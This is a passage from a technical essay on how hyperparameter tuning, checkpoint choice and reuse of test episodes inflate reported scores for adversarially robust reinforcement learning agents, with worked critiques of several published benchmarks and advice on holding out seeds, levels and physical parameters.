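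Patterson and colleagues' remedy was to choose one setting per algorithm for all six tasks and then re-test it with 250 runs. The ranking over the six tasks combined was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers, even when the choice was based on only three runs per setting and task. Rankings on individual tasks remained less reliable. The remedy also changes the comparison to which algorithm does best with a single setting for every task, so an algorithm that needs different settings for different tasks will score worse.

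The remedy worked only when settings were chosen on all six tasks. In simulated papers where settings were chosen on two random tasks and tested on all six, the rankings varied widely even with 100 runs per setting and task. With three runs, only about 40% of the simulated papers had the correct order. More runs on the same two tasks can't show that a setting fails on a third.

The 2024 paper also plots the regret for each way of choosing a setting, which is the difference between the true performance of the best setting and that of the chosen one. The paper calls this "bias", but it doesn't include the amount by which the reported score is too high. With ten or fewer runs, the regret from tuning each task separately was several times as large as the regret from choosing one setting for all six tasks.

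### Older advice from algorithm configuration

Using separate seeds for tuning and testing was standard advice in algorithm configuration before Eimer and colleagues measured the gaps. This field studies the automatic tuning of programs such as logic solvers, whose speed depends on dozens of parameters and on the problem they are given. In *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017) warned of "over-tuning" and told users to set aside test problems before tuning begins.

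In one of their examples, a program tuned 75 parameters of the solver Clasp on 484 chess-like placement problems, and they checked the results on 351 others. They ran the search 16 times and found that it reliably made the solver much faster. Heavy tuning can therefore produce real gains, and readers can believe these gains because they were measured on separate test problems.

### Adversarial training on images

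The closest evidence that involves attacks comes from image classification. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained classifiers on attacked images in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Robustness on new images peaked partway through training and then declined, so the choice of checkpoint mattered a great deal. Choosing the best checkpoint on the test images leaks test information into the choice. When they chose with a small set of held-out training images instead, the classifier was nearly as robust on the test images as the one chosen on the test images themselves.

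Choosing a checkpoint on the test set therefore did little harm in that case, probably because the standard test set has 10,000 images and neighbouring checkpoints make many of the same mistakes. Scores for checkpoints of a walking robot compared on 50 episodes are much noisier, and two checkpoints may fall over in different episodes.

### The best of ten seeds

Supervised learning offers far larger samples. Roth compared proper and improper testing on 2,047 two-class tabular datasets, using AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

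Reporting the best of ten random seeds instead of their mean raised AUC by 0.045 on average. In a second experiment, which varied the number of seeds, the increase with ten seeds was only 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the algorithm and on how the experiment varies the seed.

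The second experiment is also a good test of the formula for equally good candidates, in which the inflation is σ times m<sub>K</sub>, because different seeds of one algorithm on one dataset are nearly equally good. The last column uses σ = 0.0104, chosen to match the result for ten seeds.

| Seeds tried | Measured inflation, random forests | σm<sub>K</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
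| 25 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Roth fitted a logarithmic curve to the same five figures, but the simple formula, with one fitted parameter, predicts them to within about 0.001.

Choosing among ten model configurations by test score raised AUC by 0.040 compared with picking one at random, with an increase on 92% of datasets. The 0.040 includes both inflation and the real advantage of picking a better configuration. In the earlier notation, it is the winner's score minus the average true value of all the candidates, which is larger than the inflation alone, the winner's score minus its own true value.

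Roth separates the two parts by assuming that the seed effect is pure noise. On that assumption, noise accounts for about 90% of the increase at the median dataset size of around 1,900 rows. At 100,000 rows the increase is still 0.035, but almost all of it is a real difference between algorithms.

The seed effect fell from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000, but the datasets also changed between those sizes. The figures up to 2,000 rows come from 239 datasets, and the later ones come from a group of 152. If the effect shrank with the square root of the number of rows, as Roth proposes, it would have been about 0.037 at 5,000 rows. Between 50 and 2,000 rows, it fell by a factor of 2.3, while square-root scaling would have reduced it by a factor of 6.3. The effect may vanish by 5,000 rows in those 152 datasets, but that is weak evidence for a general threshold.

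Other researchers can't yet check these numbers because Roth has not released the raw results. Roth wrote the preprint alone and used language models as principal tools for the analysis and programming.

### Overtuning

The measurements so far mostly concern scores that are too high. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer also asked how often a search ends with a worse setting than one it had already found. Let λ*<sub>t</sub> be the leader after t trials, meaning the setting with the lowest validation error so far, and let test(λ) be the true error of a setting. Overtuning is then

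$$\mathrm{ot}_t = \mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t} \mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})$$

The second term is the true error of the best setting that led the search at any point. Relative overtuning divides the difference by the largest true improvement that any leader made over the first setting tried. A value of 0 means that the search ended with its best leader, and a value above 1 means that it ended with a setting worse than the first one tried.

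Suppose a developer's first setting has a true robust return of 800. A later setting with a true return of 1,000 takes the lead, but the final setting, with a true return of 950, is selected because its validation score is 1,100. Overtuning is 50, the return lost by abandoning the better setting. Relative overtuning divides that loss by the 200 gained between the first setting and the better one, which gives 0.25. The gap between the final setting's validation score and its true return is 150. If the better setting had stayed in the lead with a validation score of 1,150, the gap would still be 150, but overtuning would be zero.

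Schneider and colleagues calculated relative overtuning for searches from seven published collections, all in supervised learning. About 60% of the searches had no overtuning, 70% had a value below 0.1, and about 10% had severe overtuning, with a value above 1. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two others had some in more than half of their searches and severe cases in more than 15%.

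These shares exclude the roughly 38.5% of searches in which no leader improved on the first setting by at least 0.001, because the division makes little sense when the improvement is close to zero. But the excluded group also contains any search that began with the truly best setting and then moved to a worse one, so the 10% figure may leave out some cases in which tuning only did harm.

The same paper estimates the gap itself from 14,400 searches, each of which tried 500 settings on one of ten data sources. For a regularised linear classifier tuned on 500 rows with a single validation split, the fitted gap in accuracy was 0.030. It fell to about 0.005 with 5,000 rows, and to about 0.002 when each setting's score was averaged over five rounds of five-fold cross-validation. For CatBoost, a more flexible method, the gap in AUC was about 0.072.

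A gap of 0.030 is much smaller than independent errors would give. The validation split held 100 rows, so at an accuracy of 80% each score would have a standard error of 0.04. With independent errors, the best of 500 equally good settings would then score about 0.12 above its true accuracy. But all the settings were scored on the same 100 rows, so they shared much of their error, and some were clearly better than others. Retraining the winner on all 500 rows before the test probably narrowed the gap further.

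Some searches drew a new validation split for every setting, so the settings had less of their error in common. With a single split per setting and AUC as the measure, this increased the gap by 0.055, as expected. It also reduced the final regret by 0.006, so the gap is a poor guide to whether a search has chosen well. A shared split can favour settings that happen to suit its rows, and new splits spread that risk. Across all the conditions tested, however, new splits slightly increased overtuning.

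### Evidence of little harm

In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting in competitions on Kaggle, according to a summary by Schneider and colleagues. Competitors on this website repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public test set, so large errors should be obvious there if test reuse always caused them.

This is consistent with the theory. On a test set of 10,000 examples, the score of a model that is about 90% accurate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The best of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would therefore look only about one point too good. Real competitors often use similar methods and make similar mistakes, which reduces this overestimate further.

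Recht and colleagues built a new test set for the image collection ImageNet in 2019, and every model they tried lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, because the models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one. Roth instead attributes the drop to years of reuse of the old test set, but the result isn't good evidence of selection inflation.

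### Which results apply to robust agents

The luck in training runs almost certainly affects defended agents too. Many of them learn with PPO, the algorithm that Eimer and colleagues tuned on Acrobot, and a defence doesn't remove the random starting weights or the random stream of experience. Training against a learned attacker adds a second learner whose results also depend on luck. A penalty such as SA-Reg might make training runs more alike, but none of these studies tested that.

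The size of the inflation is much less likely to carry over to the choice of a defence. Eimer and colleagues searched up to 14 hyperparameters at once, with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.1, a range that probably includes many settings that fail completely. A developer who tries six values of κ around settings that already work has fewer candidates and fewer failures among them, so the inflation in her scores could be much smaller. But if agents that walk well without an attack fall over under attack in only some training runs, their scores will split into two groups, as DQN's did on Cartpole, and three runs per candidate will again be unreliable.

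The reassuring results from large test sets apply least to reinforcement learning. In the example of ten defences with 40 episodes each, one standard error was 95 points on a return of 1,000, or 9.5%, compared with 0.3 percentage points for the Kaggle-sized test set. A developer can reduce the 9.5% by running more episodes, but her comparison of methods also depends on three or five training runs, which have no equivalent in an image or tabular test set. For the same reason, a threshold such as 5,000 rows can't be converted into a number of episodes.

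The error could be larger than any of these figures if the test leaves out some attackers, and running more episodes wouldn't reduce that part of the error. In the reinforcement learning and tabular studies, nobody was trying to make the agent or classifier fail, so a large enough test would have revealed its true score. The image study used attacks, but it compared ways of choosing a checkpoint and didn't measure how much a stronger attack would have lowered the score.

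## Where can selection touch the test in published robust reinforcement learning?

Researchers who publish scores for defended agents usually describe how they picked the agents in their tables. Readers can often work out from these descriptions which scores the researchers used to choose and the direction of any bias. Researchers who don't mention separate test episodes may still have used some, so the omission is only weak evidence that they didn't.

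### How Andam and colleagues chose their agents

Andam and colleagues compared six defences, including a new one of their own called Advis, short for adversarial importance sampling. Advis estimates an agent's return under attack from episodes that the agent played without any attack. It takes the same worst case as RADIAL, within guaranteed bounds on the network's output, and treats it as a policy, π<sup>wc</sup>. Each episode τ then receives a weight:

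$$\rho(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here π is the policy that played the episode. The weight is large if the worst-case policy would probably have taken the same actions. The weighted average of the returns estimates the return under attack, and an extra term in the training loss raises this estimate or keeps it close to the ordinary return. Advis therefore doesn't need a learned attacker or an extra network.

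For every method, Andam and colleagues tried a grid of settings and trained with three random seeds. They then narrowed the field in three steps:

1. They discarded agents that performed poorly without an attack.
2. They attacked the remaining agents with 20 randomly sampled learned attackers and discarded those that were not robust.
3. They attacked the survivors with the full suite of 2,328 learned attackers and kept the setting with the best robust performance.

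Their main results table gives each winner's lowest return under that same suite. They describe no separate attackers, seeds or episodes for the table, but they may still have run the winners again. They say that evaluating the six reported methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment, excluding "the additional evaluations used for hyperparameter selection". That could mean they evaluated the winners a second time, or that they split the CPU-hours of a single evaluation into two parts. Their software library, advrl, saves the seeds and the return of every episode, so the files from their experiments should show which they did.

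If the table reuses the scores from step 3, each winner's score includes the luck that helped it win. Running the winners on fresh episodes would remove only the luck that came from the original episodes.

The first step doesn't use attacked returns, so it can't leak them, but it does need a cut-off, which Andam and colleagues don't give. On Hopper, the Advis agent has the lowest return without attack of the six methods (2,600, against 3,106 to 3,555 for the others), so a strict enough cut-off would have removed it.

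### A lead of 83 points

Advis has the highest worst-case return on all three robots, but its lead on HalfCheetah is small.

| Robot | Advis | Best rival | Lead | Standard error of the lead, from episodes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,111 | 4,028 (RADIAL) | 83 | 29 |
| Hopper | 1,569 | 1,128 (SA-Reg) | 441 | 30 |
| Walker2d | 2,155 | 1,624 (PA-ATLA) | 531 | 62 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, assuming 1,000 episodes per score. It is rough partly because each score is an interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the episodes.

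On HalfCheetah, Advis leads RADIAL by 83 points, which is much smaller than the standard deviation of single-episode returns (729 for Advis and 533 for RADIAL). Over 1,000 episodes most of that noise averages out, and the lead is nearly three standard errors. If nobody had selected the agents on these scores, the lead would be fairly good evidence that the trained Advis agent does better than the trained RADIAL agent against this suite.

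The 83-point lead is poor evidence that Advis is the better method. Suppose robust returns differ between training runs with a standard deviation of 300, as in the earlier example of ten methods. The difference between two three-run averages then has a standard error of about 245, three times the lead. For 83 points to be at least two standard errors, the standard deviation between runs would have to be about 50 or less. Andam and colleagues don't report how much their runs differed or how they got one row of the table from three training runs. The row could be an average, a pool of all the episodes or a single chosen run. If it were the best of three, each score would include a further upward bias.

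Their appendix has some evidence on HalfCheetah that is less exposed to selection. Under Robust SARSA, Advis scored 4,644 and RADIAL 4,035 at an attack budget of 0.05, and 4,119 and 4,028 at the full budget of 0.15. They don't mention using the smaller budgets to choose settings, so the 609-point lead at 0.05 suggests that the Advis agent really is better against weaker attacks. The full-budget scores match those in the main table, so these are probably the same trained agents, with the same luck in training. Advis's lead also shrinks on Hopper as the budget grows. Under Robust SARSA, it is ahead of SA-Reg by 640 points at 0.05, 250 at the main table's 0.075 and 37 at 0.1.

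Andam and colleagues also trained agents in new runs with another algorithm, A3C. Advis again came first on all three robots, but this comparison included only two other defences, SA-Reg and RADIAL, and one attack, Robust SARSA. On Hopper, Advis won by 996 to 992, a difference of less than one standard error even if each score comes from 1,000 episodes. The A3C results support an advantage much better on Walker2d, where it won by 2,170 to 1,726, than on Hopper.

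The ranking of the methods can also depend on how one summarises returns across attackers. Besides the single lowest return, Andam and colleagues report the average return over the worst fraction α of attackers. On Walker2d, Advis beats SA-Reg when α is at most 0.02 (about 47 of the 2,328 attackers) but loses to it at larger values up to 0.1, the largest fraction they plot. A researcher who saw such curves before deciding which summary to publish could choose an α that makes either method win. Andam and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing the curves.

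### Does equal tuning cancel the bias?

Every method went through the same three steps, so each winner's score is inflated, but much of the inflation cancels when one winner's score is subtracted from another's. This cancellation doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether 4,111 is the return to expect from a newly trained Advis agent.

The cancellation is exact only if each method has the same number of candidates, equally noisy scores and equally large true differences between settings. In the appendix, the number of candidates differs between methods. SA-Reg and RADIAL each have four penalty strengths, three learning rates and two values of another setting, which makes 24 candidates if the policy and value networks share a learning rate, or 72 if each has its own. Advis has three learning rates for each network, five penalty strengths and three ways of handling rewards and weights,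 which makes 135 candidates. WocaR-RL has 36 candidates if its three networks share a learning rate, or 324 if each has its own.

With the assumed standard deviation of 300 between training runs, a three-run average has a standard error of 173. If all settings were equally good, the extra candidates alone would give Advis a lead of about 115 points over RADIAL with the smaller grid, or about 40 with the larger one. So unequal tuning could account for half to more than all of the lead on HalfCheetah, but only about a quarter of the lead on Hopper. On Walker2d, Advis's closest rival is PA-ATLA, whose grid may be as large as Advis's, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the lead there.

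These figures are guesses, because nobody has reported the standard deviation they depend on and the settings are surely not all equally good. The number of candidates could also be larger. Andam and colleagues tested three versions of the Advis loss and three ways of computing the weighted average. They found that the best loss differed between environments and recommended tuning it, but their list of tuned settings includes neither the loss nor the averaging method. If they used attacked return to choose both separately for each robot, Advis had up to 1,215 candidates.

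Researchers also choose which versions of the rival methods to run. To isolate each method's contribution, Andam and colleagues tested the methods without the SA-Reg penalty that earlier researchers had often combined with them. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported worst-case returns of 4,806 on HalfCheetah, 1,772 on Hopper and 3,239 on Walker2d for SA-ATLA combined with that penalty and a network with memory. All three are higher than Advis's scores. The scores aren't directly comparable, since Andam and colleagues used a newer version of the simulator, many more attackers and shorter training. But the Advis table shows only that Advis beats the rivals' components separately, and a developer choosing a defence could use them in combination.

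### The best filter in each row

Mohan and colleagues describe no tuning. They trained three algorithms with default settings in both LunarLander and the highway simulator, which gave six agents. They tested each agent under four attack conditions and eight defence options, making 192 combinations. The conditions were no attack, FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the two most influential sensor readings in each iteration. They ran each combination for 600 episodes, with 40 episodes for each of three seeds at each of five attack budgets.

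Selection enters when somebody uses the results table to choose a defence. The table has one row for each agent and attack, and seven columns, one for no filter and six for filters, with the best defence in each row in bold. It has no column for the eighth defence option, presumably the library's remaining filter, which maps each reading into the range from −1 to 1. It also gives no standard deviations or standard errors. A developer who finds the row for her agent, takes the filter in bold and quotes its score has chosen and tested the filter on the same episodes.

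How much this matters depends on the noise in each score. The score is the area under the return curve, with straight lines between the five budgets, so the budget of 0.025 gets 40% of the weight and the budget of zero gets 5%. A standard deviation of 40% of the return without attack seems plausible for single episodes in LunarLander, which adds 100 points for a safe landing and subtracts 100 for a crash. Each score would then have a standard error of about 0.019 if the errors at the five budgets were independent, and about 0.037 if they were the same. The errors could be correlated because RoAd-RL computes episode seeds without using the budget, so the 600 episodes have only 120 different seeds.

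The first row of the table is the LunarLander agent trained with DQN, under FGSM. It scored 0.793 with no filter, 0.794 with the running median and 0.805 with the moving average. The other four filters did clearly worse. If the running median and the moving average had no effect, the better of the two would still beat the unfiltered score by 0.56 standard errors on average, or between 0.011 and 0.021. The observed gain of 0.012 is therefore about what two useless filters would produce. All filters were tested on the same episode seeds, so some of the luck is shared and the expected gain may be somewhat smaller, but 0.012 would still be weak evidence that the moving average helps.

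The same agent's results under the other two attacks confirm this. The moving average raised the score from 0.848 to 0.871 under PGD and lowered it from 0.920 to 0.885 under JSMA. The moving average is the best defence in the first row alone, but averaged over the three attacks, the agent scored 0.854 both with and without it.

The gain for the SAC agent in LunarLander is much harder to explain by selection. Under PGD, the moving average raised its score by 0.162, from 0.590 to 0.752. On the same assumptions, that is three to six standard errors of a difference between two scores, whereas the best of six useless filters would gain at most about 0.05 on average. Other results in the table also support the gain. The running median, which smooths the readings similarly, raised the score to 0.656, and the moving average helped a little under both other attacks.

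Even so, the gain was measured on one trained SAC agent. Mohan and colleagues list a single training result for each algorithm and task, so the three seeds appear to be evaluation seeds. Another SAC agent might rely on sudden changes in its readings and do worse with a moving average, as the SAC agent in the highway simulator did.

Across all 18 rows, the best filter beats no filter in ten and scores below it in five. In the other three, every option scored 1.000. Six of the ten gains are 0.035 or less. Three of the four larger gains belong to the LunarLander agent trained with PPO, which played so badly without attack that Mohan and colleagues warn against reading its scores as robustness. Its highest score, 1.884 with added random noise, is also the highest in the table, so anyone who selected the largest number would choose the least meaningful row. The fourth larger gain is the one from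 0.590 to 0.752.

Mohan and colleagues also describe each agent by its best average reward over 200 consecutive training episodes. For the DQN agent in LunarLander this is 273.4, which probably overstates how well the agent plays because it is the highest of about 4,000 overlapping averages. This doesn't affect the filter scores, because each is divided by a return that they measured without attack in the benchmark itself.

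### Tuning that helps the rival

Choosing settings by their returns under attack can also understate the advantage of the researchers' own method. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues tried values of κ between 0.000001 and 1 for SA-PPO and trained 21 agents with each. They kept the value whose median agent had the highest worst-case return "under all attacks". SA-PPO's published score comes from the same kinds of attack, and they mention no separate test, so the score is probably somewhat too high. Since SA-PPO was the method they were trying to beat, inflating its score makes the advantage of their own method, SA-ATLA, look smaller.

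They also tuned SA-ATLA, on a smaller scale, by varying the attacker's learning rates and how much both learners explored. They don't say which score they used to choose the settings. If they used the attacked return, SA-ATLA's score is inflated too. SA-ATLA also had more settings to tune than SA-PPO, so the direction of the net bias is uncertain.

On most robots, the advantage of the combined method, SA-ATLA with the SA-Reg penalty and memory, is too large for selection to matter much. It scored 3,765 against 2,511 for SA-PPO on Ant, and 4,806 against 3,028 on HalfCheetah. Its lead on Walker2d was smaller, at 3,239 against 2,908. With 50 episodes per score, that 331-point difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, before allowing for any selection or luck in training.

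The SA-PPO scores on Walker2d also differ surprisingly between the 2020 and 2021 papers. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported that Robust SARSA reduced the agent's return to 2,168. In 2021, they reported 3,808 for the same method, robot, budget and attack, with the same 30 attacker settings. Both papers gave a return without attack of 4,487 and a standard deviation of 61, which suggests that they tested the same agent. If so, training the attackers was much less successful the second time. The researchers may instead have used a new agent with a different κ and carried over the old no-attack figure. Whatever the reason, SA-PPO's worst-case return rose by 832 points between the papers, although the 2021 suite included a stronger attack. That rise is two and a half times the combined method's lead on Walker2d.

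Zhang and colleagues' 2020 comparison left fewer choices open. They took their PPO settings from other researchers' published search and used them unchanged for SA-PPO, so they only had to choose κ. For SA-DDPG they tried four values of κ per environment. They also computed the SA-Reg penalty in two ways and reported both results for every environment, so readers can see how much better one did than the other.

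In the Atari experiments, every trained agent faced PGD with ten steps. The most robust agents then also faced PGD with 50 steps, which did not lower their returns further. An extra attack on only the best agents can only lower their scores, so it counteracts the inflation that comes from selecting the highest scores. The 50-step attack would not reveal a weakness that PGD misses at any number of steps.

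In 2021, Zhang and colleagues also avoided choosing among checkpoints by reporting agents at the end of training, even though the Hopper agent with the combined defence had been more robust at 80% of training. If they had chosen the best checkpoint after the attack, they could have published the higher figure.

### What reporting the median run protects against

For each setup in the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues ran four kinds of attack, including random noise and Robust SARSA, on all 21 agents. They ranked the agents by their lowest return and selected the median agent. They then ran SA-RL, their strongest attack, only on that agent.

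Reporting the median removes the incentive to train more agents in the hope of a lucky one. If robust returns have a standard deviation of 300 between runs, the best of 21 agents is expected to be about 570 points above the average, and the best of 100 about 750 above. The median of 21 agents is expected to be at the average, and training more agents makes it more precise without raising it. Reporting the median also reduces bias from luck in the episodes, because the median agent is about as likely to have had unfavourable episodes as favourable ones.

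The ranking did not use SA-RL, so the score under SA-RL is a fresh test of the chosen agent. But it may not be the median score under SA-RL, because the other 20 agents never faced that attack. An agent that ranks eleventh under four attacks might rank third or eighteenth under a fifth.

Reporting a median doesn't prevent the choice among settings from inflating the result. If the runs have a standard deviation of 300, the median of 21 runs has a standard error of about 80. A developer who computes this median for each of six equally good values of κ and publishes the highest will overstate the typical run by about 100 points. The overstatement would be much larger with three runs per setting.

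The problem is worse when training either succeeds or fails completely. Suppose that, at each of six values of κ, 55% of training runs produce an agent that collapses under attack, so the typical agent is not robust. In a sample of 21 runs, the median agent is still robust with a probability of about 32%. The chance of this happening for at least one of the six values is about 90%, so the developer would probably publish a robust median agent for a setting that fails in more than half of runs.

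Even without any selection, a median can hide failed runs, which matter most to someone who will train only once. If 45% of runs fail, the median agent is usually robust, and the published score doesn't reflect the failures. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by training at least 15 agents each with PPO and SA-PPO in every environment and attacking all of them. They plotted the minimum, quartiles and maximum of the agents' returns, so readers can see how bad an unlucky training run is.

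## Which episodes, training runs and environments should be held out?

Fresh test episodes remove only the luck that changes from one episode to the next. A defence may also have won because its training runs went well, or because it happened to suit the levels or the robot in the test. Leaving attackers aside for now, a score has three sources of error:

$$X = \mu + v + r + e$$

Here μ is the method's true robust return, and v, r and e are the errors from the particular environments, training runs and episodes used. A re-test changes only the errors whose source the developer has replaced with a new sample.

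In the earlier example of ten equally good methods, with three training runs per method and 40 episodes per agent, the winner's score was about 280 points too high. If the developer attacks the same three agents again on new episodes, she removes only about 25 of those points. To remove the rest, she has to train new agents with the winning method.

| New in the final test | Claim the score can support |
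|---|---|
| Episode seeds | This trained agent is robust in this environment |
| Episode and training seeds | Agents trained this way are usually robust in this environment |
| Levels as well | They stay robust on new levels from the same generator |
| Physical parameters as well | They stay robust when mass or friction changes in the ways tested |

Eimer and colleagues list similar units for a split, and add the random seed of the tuning program. That seed matters when the published method includes automatic tuning, because repeating the search with another seed may lead to a different setting.

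### Building disjoint episode seeds

New episode seeds are the easiest thing to hold out. The RoAd-RL formula of Mohan and colleagues gives episode ℓ of an experiment with seed s the episode seed (10,007s + ℓ) mod 2<sup>31</sup>. With episodes numbered from zero, an experiment with n episodes uses the block of seeds from 10,007s to 10,007s + n − 1. The blocks of two experiment seeds s < t overlap if n is greater than 10,007(t − s). Experiments with neighbouring seeds therefore share no episode seeds if each has at most 10,007 episodes.

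Very large experiment seeds can also collide with small ones, because the count returns to zero at 2<sup>31</sup>. This first happens in experiment 214,598, where episode number 1,462 has the same seed as the first episode of experiment 0. A developer who uses dates as seeds, such as 20261007, is far past that point. She should list all her episode seeds and check that validation and test share none.

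When the numbers are small, leaving a gap between the experiment seeds used for validation and those used for the test is enough. At 1,000 episodes per experiment, experiment seeds 0 to 9 use episode seeds between 0 and 91,062, and experiment seeds 100 to 109 use episode seeds between 1,000,700 and 1,091,762. These ranges don't overlap, so the first group can be used for validation and the second for the test. Both usage examples in the RoAd-RL paper set the seeds to 0, 1 and 2, so a developer who starts from them should change the seeds before the final test.

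Different seeds don't guarantee different episodes. If an environment has only twenty starting states and no other randomness, a deterministic agent will play the same twenty episodes whatever the seeds are.

All candidates should play the same validation episodes, which makes the comparison less noisy and reduces the inflation in the chosen defence's score. The final test needs new episodes to remove the rest. These may happen to be easy, but the developer didn't choose the defence for its score on them, so the error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Rival defences should play the same new episodes. Eimer and colleagues likewise ask for one set of test seeds for all configurations.

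### New training runs

*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) trains with five seeds, scores checkpoints on a separate validation set, and reports the single run with the best validation score. Like the best of five agents in the earlier example, that run doesn't show what a typical run achieves.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to choose a checkpoint that is closer to a typical run. The researchers average the learning curves of three training runs, find the step where the average is highest, and take the checkpoint of the median run at that step. The score at that step is suitable for choosing the checkpoint but not for publication, because the highest point of a noisy curve is partly due to luck and the score is therefore probably somewhat too high.

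A developer who wants to make a claim about a method should retrain the chosen setting with training seeds that she didn't use to choose it. This takes a lot of compute, but she only has to do it for the chosen setting and the alternatives she compares it with, not for every candidate.

### Levels

In some benchmarks, such as the 16 Procgen games, the seed determines the whole level, including its layout and appearance, and not just the starting position. An agent can learn the levels it trains on without learning to play other levels well. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, recommends training on 500 levels and testing on others, and reports substantial overfitting in most of the games.

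The gap between performance on training levels and on unseen levels closes only with many more training levels. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), 1,000 training levels were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, but Procgen required more than 10,000. A developer who trains on 200 or 500 Procgen levels and compares defences on those same levels may choose the defence whose agent memorises them best.

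Procgen's standard protocol divides the levels into training and test levels, which leaves none for choosing settings. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) compared settings by their average test return over all 16 games, with four training runs per setting. If the published scores came from that comparison, they would partly reflect the winning setting's luck. Because the supply of levels is practically unlimited, new training runs tested on newly drawn levels would give a fair score.

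Current work uses several different versions of the split:

- *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses levels 0 to 199 for training and all levels from 200 onwards for testing.
- *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same training levels but draws the test levels from the whole easy distribution. That includes the 200 training levels, though they are a negligible share of it.
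- *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports scores on the 200 training levels themselves. These scores measure how well agents learn a fixed set of levels, so a reader can't use them as evidence about new ones.

Validation levels are easy to add because Procgen lets the user set the first level and the number of levels. A developer could train on levels 0 to 199, choose a defence on levels 200 to 1,199, and test it on levels 10,000 to 10,999.

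When a benchmark has no official split, researchers have to make one. *Vintix II* (2026) divided 21 tasks in the driving simulator MetaDrive into 16 for training and 5 for testing. A seed fixes each task's road map, but the starting lane varies between episodes, so a thousand test episodes would cover many starts but only five maps. *Vintix II* also held out 3 of 12 environments in another benchmark, ControlGym, preferring those with a close relative among the training environments. The ControlGym result is therefore evidence about transfer to related environments rather than to any environment in the benchmark.

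*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends held-out seeds as the standard for all reinforcement learning, including work that isn't about generalisation. But the survey also points out that when levels are purely generated, a developer can't use the seed to request lower friction or heavier objects, because the seed has no meaning. For claims about such changes, she needs an environment where she can set them directly.

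### Masses and frictions

When the developer controls the physical parameters, she can hold out new values or new combinations of them. In the survey's example, an agent trains either with friction between 0.5 and 1 and gravity fixed at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 and friction fixed at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 repeats a training condition. A test with both at 0.5 is a new combination of familiar values, and a test with friction at 0.2 is outside the training range. The survey formally defines new combinations as points inside the convex hull of the training set, but its own examples lie outside that hull, so the plain description, "a new combination of familiar values", is the better guide.

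Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, used a full train, validation and test split for robust agents. Their attacker adds a push to the agent's actions, of at most a quarter of the agent's own maximum, and doesn't change what the agent observes. Their defence trains the agent against several such attackers and picks one at random for each episode. They compared populations of three and five attackers with a single attacker, with ordinary PPO, and with domain randomisation, which trains the agent under randomly drawn masses and frictions.

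They chose settings by the average return on a grid of changed simulators, because a high return in training might only mean that the attacker was weak. For Hopper, they multiplied the torso's mass and all frictions by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. For HalfCheetah and Ant, the factors were 0.5 to 1.5 for mass and 0.1 to 0.9 for friction. They then trained ten agents with each chosen setting and tested them on eight further tasks per robot.

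On the validation grid, every part of the robot and the floor had the same friction factor. In the test tasks, some parts had the highest factor from the grid and the rest had the lowest. One Hopper task, for example, used 1.3 for the torso and leg and 0.7 for the floor, thigh and foot. The test therefore covers new combinations of friction factors already on the grid, but no new masses.

| Robot and tasks | PPO | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers | Domain randomisation |
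|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, test | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, test | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Ant, test | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The validation rankings mostly matched the test rankings. The same method came first in validation and testing on all three robots, and 26 of the 30 pairs of methods kept their order. In each of the four pairs that changed order, the validation scores were less than 90 points apart.

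The scores themselves changed much more, but this isn't selection inflation. Every method lost about half its return on Ant because the test tasks were harder, while three of the five scored slightly higher on HalfCheetah's test tasks than in validation. To measure selection inflation, Vinitsky and colleagues would have had to compare their tuning scores with scores from new runs on the same grid.

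The validation score for domain randomisation is really a training score, because its agents trained on masses and frictions drawn from the validation ranges. On Hopper, its agents led the three-attacker agents by 623 points in validation but by only 38 in the test. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar design. The validation environments guide its new method only through their returns, while domain randomisation trains on them directly. Only the test on unseen physical parameters compares the two methods fairly.

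Vinitsky and colleagues also leave the population size open, concluding that a population of "three and/or five" attackers beats a single attacker on every robot. A developer who chose the size by validation score would take three attackers for Hopper and five for HalfCheetah and Ant. In the test, these populations would beat the single attacker by 685 points on Hopper and 742 on HalfCheetah, but lose by 3 on Ant, which is effectively a tie.

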